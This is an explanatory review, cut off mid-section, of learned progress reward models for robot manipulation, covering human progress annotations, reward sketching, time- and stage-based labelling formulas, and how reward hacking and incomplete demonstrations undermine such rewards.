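# Robustness of learned reward functions to reward hacking and incomplete demonstrations

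## What is a progress annotation, and how does it become a reward?

A progress reward is an estimate of how much of a task a robot has completed, used in training to improve the robot's behaviour. The estimate usually comes from a learned model, a neural network trained on recordings of the task and labels for those recordings. Some of the labels come directly from people, who watch a recording and rate the robot's progress from 0 to 100. Most of the work concerns robot manipulation, where an arm has to grasp, move or assemble objects. With a learned model, nobody has to write a new scoring rule for every task, but the robot learns from the model's estimates, which can be wrong.

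Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its guide. Take a robot arm that must pick up a cup from a table and place it on a shelf. Several times a second the controller receives camera images and joint positions, its evidence about the state of the scene, and issues a motor command, the action. The rule that chooses an action is the policy, usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each step. One execution of the task by the policy is a rollout, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

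G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimiser, the training or search process, changes the policy to increase the expected return.

Training usually starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person operating the robot. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person drives the arm by remote control and corrects its course by eye while a computer logs the observations and commands at every step. A policy that imitates a few dozen demonstrations may get the cup onto the shelf some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then improve it.

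### Why a success signal teaches slowly

The simplest reward for the cup task is 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. It matches what people want, but it carries little information. At ten commands a second, a twenty-second attempt contains 200 actions, all scored by a single number. After a failure, the reward is the same whether the arm grasped the cup poorly or grasped it well and then hit the edge of the shelf. Working out which actions contributed to success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. It is worst early in training, when an arm may make many attempts without succeeding and every return is 0.

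In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) encountered this problem on a real robot arm. When they rewarded only success, training did not improve the policy at putting corn into a pot or opening a drawer. When they added a reward at every step, the policy succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on both tasks. The added reward came from a classifier that separates successful attempts from failed ones, so the result is evidence for dense rewards in general rather than for progress estimates.

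*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for success alone with a reward based on estimated progress. After 30 practice rollouts on a real robot, the policy trained on success alone picked up an eraser in 9 of 30 trials, and the policy trained with the progress reward did so in 17 of 30. On a two-armed hand-over, the counts were 5 and 14. Thirty trials is a small sample, but the gap is wide on both tasks.

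An engineer could also write a dense reward by hand, using the distance from the gripper to the cup and then from the cup to the shelf. This is practical in simulation, where the program can read the position of every object. A real arm relies mostly on camera images, and a rule written for cups does not apply to folding cloth.

### Progress and other kinds of label

*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as the degree to which a task is complete, from 0 (not begun) to 100 (finished). A progress annotation is the number a person assigns to one moment of a recorded execution. For the cup, an annotator might give 0 while the arm is at rest, 35 once the gripper holds the cup, 70 when the cup hangs over the shelf, and 100 when the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper has let go. The start and finish values are fixed, but the annotator has to judge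 the values in between.

Other labels record different things about the same video. Suppose the arm grips the cup, drops it on the table halfway, picks it up again and puts it on the shelf.

| Label | What the annotator states | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | Whether the cup ended up on the shelf | Yes |
| Scalar rating | How good the execution was, from 1 to 10 | 6, because of the drop |
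| Pairwise preference | Which of two recordings is better | The other one, which had no drop |
| Progress annotation | How much of the task is complete at each chosen moment | 0, 35, 50, 10, 35, 70, 100 |

A rating and a progress annotation are both numbers, so they are easy to confuse. A rating measures quality, so a clumsy run keeps its lower mark to the end, whereas progress falls at the drop and then recovers in full, a pattern that Yu and colleagues also found in people's answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains that preferences are popular because researchers assume that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. But preferences have no fixed scale, so the better of two recordings may still be bad.

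Not every score from 0 to 100 is a progress annotation in this sense, either. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, use data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators give each rollout one score, with intermediate values for partial success. That score doesn't show when during the rollout the robot made progress or lost it.

How much progress a mistake undoes depends on the task. In *Grana*, a progress model from NVIDIA, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model aeroplane assembled in nine subtasks. With six complete and a screw halfway in, progress is 6.5/9. If the robot drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, because the robot has to restart the insertion but the wing is still in place.

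Yu and colleagues want progress to depend only on the state, not on the path that led to it, but a single image doesn't always show the full state. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey from July 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that when a robot must pick and place several objects, the first and second picks can look nearly identical, although the task is further along by the second. They therefore treat progress as something a model must infer from the history of the execution, and many models take video clips as input for this reason.

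### From a recording to a policy

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early, complete version of the pipeline, built at DeepMind. Later systems have replaced most of its components but kept the steps in the same order.

The laboratory first recorded the arm as operators steered it with a six-axis mouse or a virtual-reality controller. It stored all of these demonstrations, including the roughly 15 per cent that failed, along with rollouts by earlier policies and long stretches in which a script moved the gripper at random.

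People then label some of the recordings. Cabi and colleagues had annotators drag a cursor through a video to draw a curve of progress beneath it, with a band at the top for frames in which the task was done. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Entering separate numbers is slower. Cao and colleagues found that it took 2.6 minutes of work per minute of video, compared with 1.5 when annotators marked only where subtasks ended and where the execution went badly, and a formula filled in the curve. Because of such time savings, many "progress labels" are not direct human judgements.

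Engineers fit the reward model to the labels by adjusting a network until its output for a given moment agrees with the annotation, and then apply it to unlabelled recordings. What counts as agreement varies. Cabi and colleagues trained their network to put pairs of frames from one recording in the annotator's order, and to score finished frames high and unfinished ones lower, without requiring it to reproduce the drawn values. Newer models usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, takes the task instruction, an image of the starting scene, a few recent images and, if available, a picture of the goal, and outputs a number from 0 to 1.

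That number still has to become a reward. A simple way is to subtract:

rₜ = P(sₜ₊₁) − P(sₜ)

Here P(sₜ) is the model's progress score for the state at step t. If closing the gripper raises the score from 0.10 to 0.35, the reward for that step is 0.25, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.10 gives a reward of −0.40. Cao and colleagues add up discounted differences like these over short sequences of actions. Progress scores can be converted into rewards in other ways, and some are easier for a policy to exploit than others.

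The last step is to train the policy. Cabi and colleagues used their reward model to assign rewards to the stored experience, including recordings made for other tasks, and trained the policy on that data without moving the robot. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained on a live arm instead. After each attempt, they computed rewards from the model's progress estimates and a person's success label, then updated the policy. A reward model is frozen if nobody changes it while the policy trains against it. The alternative is to send new rollouts back for annotation, which Cabi and colleagues did two or three times per task.

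Tian and colleagues define the goal of this last stage as finding the policy parameters φ that maximise the expected value of R(o₁, …, o_T; c), where R is a reward model with parameters θ, o₁, …, o_T are the observations of a rollout, and c is the instruction. The true reward, whether the cup really is on the shelf, is not in that expression. It affects training only as far as the model tracks it, and the model may track it poorly. In one of the test videos of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, a robot failed to pour out the contents of a cup, and a person gave the attempt 0.4. The score from Robometer, a general-purpose progress model that they had not yet adapted to their tasks, rose to 0.77 on the motion of the cup alone, an overestimate known as a false positive.

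### What the model may output

Zhang and colleagues classify progress models by the form of their output. The most common form is a score for a state, such as 0.7 for a cup above the shelf. Scores are easy to reuse, but depending on the model, 0.7 can mean the fraction of the task completed, the probability of success, or the degree of resemblance to a picture of the goal.

Some models instead compare an image from before an action with one from after it to estimate whether the arm moved the task forward or back, and by how much. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs feedback on individual actions. But recovering total progress requires adding up these estimated changes, and small errors can accumulate.

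A model may also output only a ranking, such as which of two frames is further along or which of two rollouts is better. This supervision is easier to collect because it takes comparisons rather than calibrated values, but the ranking must still be converted to a number before a policy can train on it. Zhang and colleagues also include a form in which a language model writes a program that computes the reward from variables such as the cup's position. Such programs work where those variables are available, which in practice means simulation or a heavily instrumented laboratory.

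### Reward hacking and coverage

Whether a progress reward is robust depends on two questions. The first is what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model. Yu and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns a point for each room it cleans, so it repeatedly dirties and cleans the same room. They suggest that progress annotations would expose this behaviour, because a person can see that the house is getting no cleaner. That is plausible when a person is watching, but a policy in training gets its reward from a model of such judgements, and it may find behaviour that the model scores highly and a person would not.

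Reward hacking here means behaviour that raises the learned reward while the true reward stays flat or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. One of their examples is a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which its reward model wrongly rewarded. The arm with the cup could similarly hold the cup in front of the shelf, at an angle that makes the cup appear to stand on the shelf.

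*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the one that produced the training recordings. A learned or hand-written reward correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising that reward leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a reward model can do well on recorded rollouts and still fail in training, because optimisation changes the behaviour and the correlation may not hold for the new behaviour.

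Coverage is the share of a task's relevant states and stages that appears in the training data, and demonstrations are incomplete when some are missing. If every recording shows an upright cup and a clean grasp, the data contain no cup on its side and no gripper that closed on air. The model still returns a score for these out-of-distribution states. Such gaps are common. Tian and colleagues note that failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect, and that robotics datasets often filter them out. A model with poor coverage can score a video incorrectly even when no optimiser is involved. A policy can also sometimes exploit a reward without leaving familiar states, for example by repeating a rewarded stage.

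The two problems are connected because optimisers often reach states that the data did not cover. In Cabi and colleagues' early rounds of training, when the reward model still had limited coverage, policies often exploited "delusions", their term for high rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted.

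## How reliable are people's progress judgements, and what rewards have they produced?

Yu and colleagues tested progress annotations in three studies. Two were online, with 76 crowd workers in total, and one was in a university atrium, with 40 passers-by. For comparison, they also collected scalar ratings on the same 0 to 100 scale.

The first online study measured effort. Forty workers watched a robot perform three short tasks: reaching, pouring and spinning. Half gave progress values and half gave ratings, ten per task. The two groups' answers to the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly. The progress group took 22 minutes and 3 seconds on average, and the rating group took 23 minutes and 10 seconds. Yu and colleagues conclude that giving progress values takes no extra time or effort, which is slightly stronger than their data support. With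 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, were between 0.3 and 1, which is only weak evidence that the groups were alike.

### Five attempts at making tea

The second online study compared workers' progress values with the robot's actual progress. Another 36 workers, again in two groups, watched a robot steep tea, a task with six sub-tasks. They saw five recordings, each chosen to show a different kind of success or failure, and gave 15 progress values for each (20 for the longest, called Corrected). Yu and colleagues built a true progress curve for every recording by adding 1 whenever the robot completed part of the task, 0 when it achieved nothing and −1 when it went backwards. The last column of the table gives the correlation between that curve and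 the workers' values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Recording | What the robot did | Final progress | Final rating | Correlation with true progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 | 0.983 |
| Imperfect | Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, then finished | 89.0 | 62.7 | 0.982 |
| Corrected | Missed the stirrer, spun without it, went back for it and finished | 94.1 | 82.0 | 0.977 |
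| Unaware | Missed the stirrer and spun without it to the end | 61.3 | 23.1 | 0.974 |
| Failure | Dropped the cup at the beginning | 23.4 | 91.0 | 0.895 |

Unlike the final ratings, the final progress values separate the three finished attempts from the two unfinished ones. Workers marked the Imperfect attempt down for a clumsy but harmless movement, and they gave the Failure recording a final rating of 91.0, although the robot had completed only one of six sub-tasks. They had probably gone back to judging the robot's latest movements, which were better than its earlier ones.

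The correlations are high, but they are a lenient test. A correlation ignores the scale of the numbers, so a person whose values are all too low can still score close to 1. In the Unaware recording, the robot completed five of the six sub-tasks, which would be 83 per cent if each counted equally, but the average answer was 61.3. A high correlation is also easy to achieve when a robot advances steadily. In the Perfect recording, elapsed time would have tracked progress nearly as well as the workers did. The recordings with mistakes are more informative. The lowest correlation, 0.895, comes from Failure, where elapsed time is a poor guide to progress. This is still a good result, because it means people clearly weren't judging progress by elapsed time alone.

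Agreement between individual workers also matters because a reward model learns from their separate answers. In the four flawed recordings, the standard deviation of the progress values was about 16 points, compared with 20 to 28 for the ratings. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that progress values are more consistent than ratings when a demonstration is not optimal. The evidence is good for Imperfect and very strong for Failure, but the differences for Unaware and Corrected just miss the usual significance threshold (p = 0.060 and 0.058), and their Bayes factors fall in the range that the paper labels "no evidence".

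Agreement also depended on what the robot did. The middle half of the progress values spanned less than 3 points at the last step of the Perfect recording, but 21 points at the last step of Unaware. People therefore disagreed most about an attempt that looked nearly complete but wasn't, and a reward model needs labels for such attempts to avoid false positives. Averaging over 18 workers smooths out much of the disagreement, but a laboratory that pays for one annotation per recording does not get that benefit.

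### People judging their own demonstrations

In the in-person study, annotators judged their own robot demonstrations. Yu and colleagues recruited people walking through the atrium, excluded anyone familiar with robots, and let the rest practise for up to three minutes with an Xbox controller. Each person then had one attempt to steer a robot arm to pick a jar of toppings from a shelf and pour some onto an ice cream. Afterwards the arm replayed the demonstration, pausing after each tenth, and the person gave a progress value and a rating at each pause.

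Of the 40 demonstrations, 34 succeeded. The team collected annotations from 34 people and discarded those from two who had answered 100 to every question. A reward model trained on those answers would have learnt that an arm at rest had finished the task, so projects like this need some check on their annotators.

The final progress value was again a good sign of success. Yu and colleagues set a threshold of 90 in advance, based on the average from the online study, and every failed demonstration ended below it. Successful ones ended at 98.8 on average, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many fell below 90. The threshold also might not carry over to other annotators, since the online workers gave the completed Imperfect recording only 89.0. The passers-by also knew from their own attempt whether the toppings had reached the ice cream. There was no true curve to compare the intermediate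 values with.

Here too, progress judgements varied less (standard deviation 11.6) than ratings (25.5). But each person judged a different demonstration, so these figures mix differences between people with differences between attempts. Only the online studies can measure how closely two annotators agree about the same recording.

One participant grasped the jar badly, could not pour from it, drove the arm back to its starting position and repeated the whole task successfully. The participant's progress values showed the restart and the eventual success. Moments like this are useful in training data because they give a model examples of lost progress.

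In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replayed the same 40 demonstrations in simulation. Two robotics experts marked every stretch that departed from an efficient execution, and a third checked their work. The paper sorts these "sidetracks" into four types: exploration, in which the person moves the arm in ways unrelated to the task, often at the start; mistakes; pauses of at least a second; and alignment, the back-and-forth movements that bring the gripper closer to its target. An average demonstration contained 14.5 sidetracks, which took up about 48 per cent of its timesteps, even though by the experts' count 33 of the 40 people succeeded.

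Fang and colleagues argue that adding random noise to a good demonstration produces the wrong kind of error for simulating an inexperienced operator. Many sidetracks have a purpose. Yu and colleagues had already seen 14 participants shake the jar to check the grip, and 17 pour a few toppings first to check the aim. Nearly three quarters of the alignment movements began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the ice cream cup. Sidetracks also clustered around changes of phase in the task, with 52 per cent of exploration and 59 per cent of mistakes within four seconds of a change. This clustering is less striking given that the task has seven phases and an average demonstration lasted 84 seconds. If the window extends four seconds on either side, more than half of the recording could lie near a change of phase anyway.

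The progress annotations were also coarse compared with the sidetracks. If 14.5 sidetracks fill 48 per cent of an 84-second recording, each lasts a little under three seconds on average, but the annotators gave a value only about every eight seconds. Most pauses and failed grasps would begin and end between two values, so a model fitted to the annotations would be trained on smooth progress across them. This matters more if the policy is rewarded for each action, several times a second, than if it is rewarded only for whether the whole attempt succeeded.

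### Agreement with an inferred reward, and the untested claim about hacking

Yu and colleagues also inferred a reward function from the atrium demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function that best accounts for recorded behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Yu and colleagues then correlated the inferred rewards with each participant's answers. The average correlation was 0.83 for progress and 0.19 for ratings. They suggest that a person's progress values may represent the reward function.

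The gap between 0.83 and 0.19 is large, but it doesn't establish that progress is the right reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the inverse problem "inherently ill-posed", because many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and agreement with one of them is little evidence of agreement with the others. The reward was also inferred from the same demonstrations that Yu and colleagues used to compare it with progress. Most of those demonstrations succeeded, so two quantities that both tend to rise towards the end of a successful attempt would correlate whatever else they measured. The comparison covers only states that the participants visited, and a policy in training visits others.

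Yu, the study's first author, lists two follow-ups on a CV. The first is *PHIRL* (Progress Heuristic for Inverse Reinforcement Learning), from a workshop at the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. The second is a 2026 version with a vision-language model in the loop, marked as ongoing.

The suggestion that progress could expose reward hacking appears only in the 2024 paper's closing discussion, with the example of the cleaning robot. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy or a reward model on the annotations, so the study never searched for behaviour that would earn undeserved progress. The closest test was the Unaware recording, in which the robot makes a stirring motion with no stirrer. The workers' progress values barely moved. This is encouraging, since Robometer raised its score for a robot that tilted a cup and poured nothing. But the researchers chose the stirring failure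 themselves, and anyone watching could see it. The study also covered only a few tasks, all short kitchen jobs with an obvious end, and Yu and colleagues leave the comparison between models trained on progress and on other feedback to future work.

### Reward sketching

Five years earlier, Cabi and colleagues had trained both a reward model and policies on human judgements of progress. In their method, called reward sketching, an annotator draws a curve whose height at frame x is the sketched value s(x), from 0 to 1.

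They noticed the same weakness in the labels that the tea study later showed. Annotators agreed well about which of two moments in a recording was further along, but not about the overall scale, so one person's 0.5 might be another's 0.7. A network trained to reproduce the values would have had to learn these personal scales as well. Cabi and colleagues therefore used a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which depends mostly on order. The first part compares two frames x and y of the same recording, where r is the network's score:

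L_rank = max(0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1), whenever s(y) − s(x) > 0.2

Suppose the annotator gave 0.35 to the frame where the gripper closes on a cup and 0.70 to the one where the cup hangs over the shelf. These values differ by more than 0.2, so the network must score the second frame at least 0.1 higher. If it gives 0.50 to the first and 0.45 to the second, the loss is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.15. If it gives 0.40 and 0.55, the loss is zero, even though neither score matches the sketch.

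Order alone would leave the network free to score a failed attempt as highly as a finished one, because the first part of the loss never compares frames from different recordings. The second part ties the scores to success. Annotators drew the curve above 0.85 when the task was done, and the loss is:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85, and max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

The total loss is L_rank + 10 × L_success, so an unfinished frame that scores 0.80 adds 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, far more than the ordering mistake above. The loss heavily penalizes scoring unfinished frames as complete but constrains intermediate scores only loosely. An unfinished frame can score up to 0.7 without adding to L_success, and frames whose sketched values differ by 0.2 or less can be in any order.

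Cabi and colleagues sketched between 585 and 1,201 recordings for each of three tasks: lifting a green block, stacking it on a red one and lifting a cloth. For stacking, that was about 3 per cent of a 193-hour dataset of 37,900 recordings. The reward model scored the rest. The team then trained policies on the stored recordings using two networks. The value network predicts a distribution of the reward that could follow an action, instead of a single average. The policy network is trained to favour the actions with the highest predicted value.

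A person judged success on the real robot, independently of the reward model. For the two block tasks, the team used ten starting positions in each of three conditions: normal objects, harder arrangements with less familiar objects, and green objects never seen in training. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the method and some of its variants.

| Variant | Lift: normal | Lift: hard | Lift: unseen | Stack: normal | Stack: hard | Stack: unseen |
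|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Without recordings of random movement | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Only recordings of the same task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value as a single average | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The policy succeeded with the cloth in 74 per cent of 50 attempts. Each figure in the table comes from ten attempts, so a difference of 10 points is a single attempt and means little, but the drop in the third row is clear. The first three rows used the same reward model and differed only in the recordings available to the policy. A policy trained only on recordings of its own task almost never succeeded, even though those recordings were the closest to what it had to do. Cabi and colleagues conclude that diverse data seems essential for this kind of training.

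### What happened when the model was wrong

The early policies found states that the reward model overrated, the "delusions" that Cabi and colleagues reported. To correct this, someone watched the policy run on the robot, noticed that it was earning a high reward for the wrong behaviour, and sketched some of those episodes. The team refitted the reward model with the new sketches and trained a new policy. After the first round, most new sketches were of the policies' own attempts, so the labels covered states the policies actually reached.

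The stacking policies improved over three rounds. The first could pick up the green block but dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red block, and the third succeeded. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrected reward, because each round also added recordings for the policy to learn from, and Cabi and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also did not count delusions before and after a correction, and stopped when the reward model's predictions seemed satisfactory. The method depends on somebody recognising the wrong behaviour from the video, so a delusion that no annotator noticed would have survived.

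In a second experiment, the team tied human feedback much more closely to training. A robot learnt to insert a USB key into a computer port from scratch, without the stored recordings of other tasks, while a person refined the reward model as training went on. The team began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and the person added about 65 sketches during training. Within eight hours the policy succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, on average over three repetitions. This is a good result for a precise task learnt from camera images, but the policy never trained against a frozen reward model for long. The experiment is evidence that human correction works while it continues, but it does not show what the policy would have done if the person had stopped after the first hour.

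Sketching also doesn't suit every task. Cabi and colleagues give the example of walking, which is cyclic and so has no point at which it is 60 per cent complete. They expect problems with tasks where speed is important, too.

### How detailed the labels need to be

Drawing curves takes time, so it would be useful to know whether a success label for each recording works as well. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared labels for individual moments with labels for whole recordings, using a simulated arm on four tasks: putting an object into a box, inserting one, sliding one and stacking a banana. Several of the researchers had worked on reward sketching, but nobody drew curves for this study. The simulator recorded whether the task was complete at each moment, and the researchers revealed a limited number of these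 records as labels of 0 or 1. The study therefore measures the value of detail in perfect labels, not how well people judge progress.

Episode-level supervision marked only which recordings contained a success at some point (between 181 and 371, depending on the task). The most reliable method started from a guess that success came late in each of these recordings and never in the others. It then trained two models on separate halves of the data and had each relabel the other's half, so that neither could just memorise the guess. Timestep-level supervision labelled every frame, but of only 16 to 47 successful recordings.

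Both approaches produced policies that performed nearly as well as those trained with the true reward. A policy that only imitated successful demonstrations reached one third to two thirds of that level. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame-by-frame labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations, while 20 to 50 demonstrations can be enough if every frame is labelled.

However, the detailed labels worked only in combination with other data. A reward model trained on the annotated successes alone did not always produce better policies than imitation. Using eight times as many annotations helped, but seldom as much as adding the unlabelled recordings and treating them all as failures. This mislabelled the recordings that were successes, but the model still improved, probably because the unlabelled recordings contain many states in which a policy goes wrong, which are rare in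 successful demonstrations. This suggests that carefully annotating progress in a second hundred successful demonstrations may help less than roughly labelling a wide range of other behaviour.

Reward models that were very accurate on labelled test recordings reliably produced good policies, but some that scored poorly did too. The choice of training algorithm mattered a great deal. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same imperfect learned reward to two algorithms. Critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value, did nearly as well as with the true reward. D4PG, which moves the policy towards whatever action has the highest estimated value, recorded or not, failed completely on all four tasks, although it reached reasonable scores on two of them with the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that an algorithm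 that stays close to recorded behaviour has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Cabi and colleagues had succeeded with an algorithm similar to D4PG, but on different tasks and with a reward model that people had corrected over several rounds.

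## What do labels built from time, stages and errors assume?

Scoring video by hand is slow, so most reward models learn from progress values computed with a formula. The formula may use only the length of the recording, or it may also use a person's marks showing where stages end and errors occur. Between those marks, the values depend on an assumption about how the robot advanced, and a model trained on them learns that assumption along with the task.

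Some experiments on these labels measure how closely a model's output matches the progress values of recordings it wasn't trained on. Those values usually come from the same formula as the training labels, so a mistake in the formula can appear in both the model and the test. Other experiments use the model to train a policy and count how often the robot succeeds.

### Normalised time

The cheapest label requires only that the recording ended in success. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the value

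yₜ = t/T

This assumes that the robot made progress at a constant rate and never lost any. For example, in one recording of the cup task, the gripper reaches the cup after 4 seconds, grasps it, and has it on the shelf at 14 seconds. In another, the gripper also reaches the cup after 4 seconds but fails to grasp it. The operator pauses, realigns the arm, and is ready to grasp again at 10 seconds. The cup is on the shelf at 20 seconds.

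| Moment | Clean recording | Recording with a failed grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper first reaches the cup | 4/14 = 0.29 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Gripper is ready to try again | – | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Cup stands on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

The failed grasp and the pause add 0.30 to the label, although the cup has not moved. The same situation, an open gripper around a cup on the table, is labelled 0.20, 0.29 and 0.50. A network that minimises squared error on these three near-identical images will predict roughly the average label, 0.33.

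At ten labels a second, each label in the second recording is 0.005 above the last, whether the arm was lifting the cup, missing it or waiting. The labels in a single recording therefore don't show which actions helped. The model can learn this only by averaging over many recordings, where useful states tend to come later. That works less well if operators tend to struggle at the same point. The formula also gives the last frame of a failed attempt a value of 1, so a laboratory has to discard failed attempts or label them some other way.

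The distortion grows with the length of the task. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied T-shirt folding, where flattening the shirt may take a few movements or many. They found that time-based labels for a fully flattened shirt could range from 0.2 to 0.8.

In *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model on time labels. They then trained a policy for a real robot to imitate recorded actions, and trained it more on the actions that the model predicted would raise progress most. This policy did worse than one that imitated all actions equally in all eight combinations of four tasks and two levels of data quality. When inserting a charger, after training on expert demonstrations, it succeeded in 26.7 per cent of 30 trials, compared with 46.7 per cent for equal imitation. Time labels did seem to help with reinforcement learning in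 simulation, where average success was 60.8 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for a success signal alone. That gap is less certain than the losses on the real robot, because each method had only three training runs.

### Stage boundaries

A person can remove much of this error by marking where each stage of the task begins and ends. SARM, short for stage-aware reward modelling, is the best-known system of this kind. Chen and colleagues first compute ᾱₖ, the average share of a recording that stage k takes up. If stage k runs from frame sₖ to frame eₖ in a particular recording, the label within it is

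yₜ = (ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁) + ᾱₖ × (t − sₖ)/(eₖ − sₖ)

In one set of 500 shirt-folding recordings, grabbing the shirt took an average of 5 per cent of the time, moving it to the centre of the table 5, flattening it 25, folding it 55 and putting it in the corner 10. The end of flattening is therefore always labelled 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, however long the operator struggled.

Within a stage, the label still rises with time, even if the robot spoils a fold and starts it again. The same half-folded shirt can therefore get labels in two recordings that differ by up to 0.55, the folding stage's share. Using finer stages lowers this limit. Chen and colleagues annotated another 200 recordings with folding split into five parts, so that no stage had a share above 0.26, but annotators then had more boundaries to find.

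The formula also assumes that a stage's average duration measures its importance, so grabbing the shirt earns only 0.05, although nothing else can happen without it. It further assumes that the stages come in a fixed order, and Chen and colleagues discarded recordings without the full sequence. Their annotators marked mistakes too, but the team excluded every recording with a mistake from the reward model's training and used clips played backwards to show it what falling progress looks like.

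SARM's scores put 35 of 36 real rollouts in the right category, where 12 were successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed. ReWiND, an earlier progress model that Chen and colleagues trained on frame positions, got 27 right and recognised only 7 of the 12 failures. In one failed rollout, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, crumpled it and then placed it in the corner. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, but SARM did not. The two models also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

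The policy test used 200 hours of mixed-quality demonstrations. The team weighted each recorded action by how much the reward model's score rose over the next 25 actions, giving it zero weight if the score fell. They then trained a policy to imitate the weighted data. The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Training method | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
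| Imitate all demonstrations equally | 1 | 0 |
| Imitate only those shorter than two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weight by ReWiND's progress scores | 6 | 3 |
| Weight by SARM's progress scores | 10 | 8 |

The improvement over plain imitation is far too large to be chance. However, a policy trained this way copies actions that people took, so it has little opportunity to exploit the reward model. The paper's only reinforcement learning experiment is a weak test of the reward because it used a simulated cube-picking task on which imitation alone already had a high success rate.

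Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, use stage boundaries differently. Their method, REDS, treats the number of the current stage as the true reward, so each new stage is worth one more point. The reward model learns to correlate with that number. Because the number is flat within a stage, a second loss makes later frames of an expert demonstration score higher:

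L = max(0, ε − [R(later frame) − R(earlier frame)])

Here R is the model's reward and ε is a small required gap. The labels again assume that the expert advances steadily within a stage, so the model must score the later frame higher even if the expert pauses or slips.

Kim and colleagues apply this loss only to expert demonstrations. They also add attempts by a policy still in training, and a program labels those attempts. Once the video no longer matches the description of the current stage closely enough, the program marks the stage as failed and assigns all remaining frames to it. This creates the opposite error. If the robot drops a table leg, picks it up and finishes the job, the labels don't count the recovery as progress.

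Kim and colleagues measured prediction using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. On attaching a leg to a piece of furniture, the distance between REDS and the stage labels was 0.07, a correlation of about 0.99. On four simulated tasks, where they could compare REDS with rewards that engineers had written separately, the distance was between 0.47 and 0.54, a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. That was still better than the other learned rewards. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a test can greatly overstate a learned reward's accuracy when its answers come from the same kind of label as the training data.

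The policy results are more persuasive because here the policy did learn by trial and error. Over 150 practice episodes on the real robot, training with REDS raised the average number of completed furniture-assembly stages from 1.10 to 2.45. Training with two other learned rewards raised it from 1.10 to 1.25 and from 1.05 to 1.10. REDS also beat the other learned rewards on eight simulated tasks, and on some of them it beat the engineers' hand-written rewards.

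### Marked errors

If annotators mark mistakes, the label can fall as well as rise. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of robots either turning parcels to show their labels or scanning medicine bottles and putting them in a basket. Annotators marked the stages and every interval in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The bottle recordings contain 400 such intervals, and the parcel recordings only 18.

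Outside the marked errors, progress rises in a straight line between stage boundaries, as in SARM. During an error that lasts L frames, the target falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

Here α is the slope before the error and v is the progress value when the error begins. The second term only stops the target from going below zero. When the error ends, the target rises again with a new slope, α⁺, which is just steep enough to reach the stage's usual final value on time:

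α⁺ = (B − (v − βL)) / (frames left in the stage)

where B is the value at the end of the stage.

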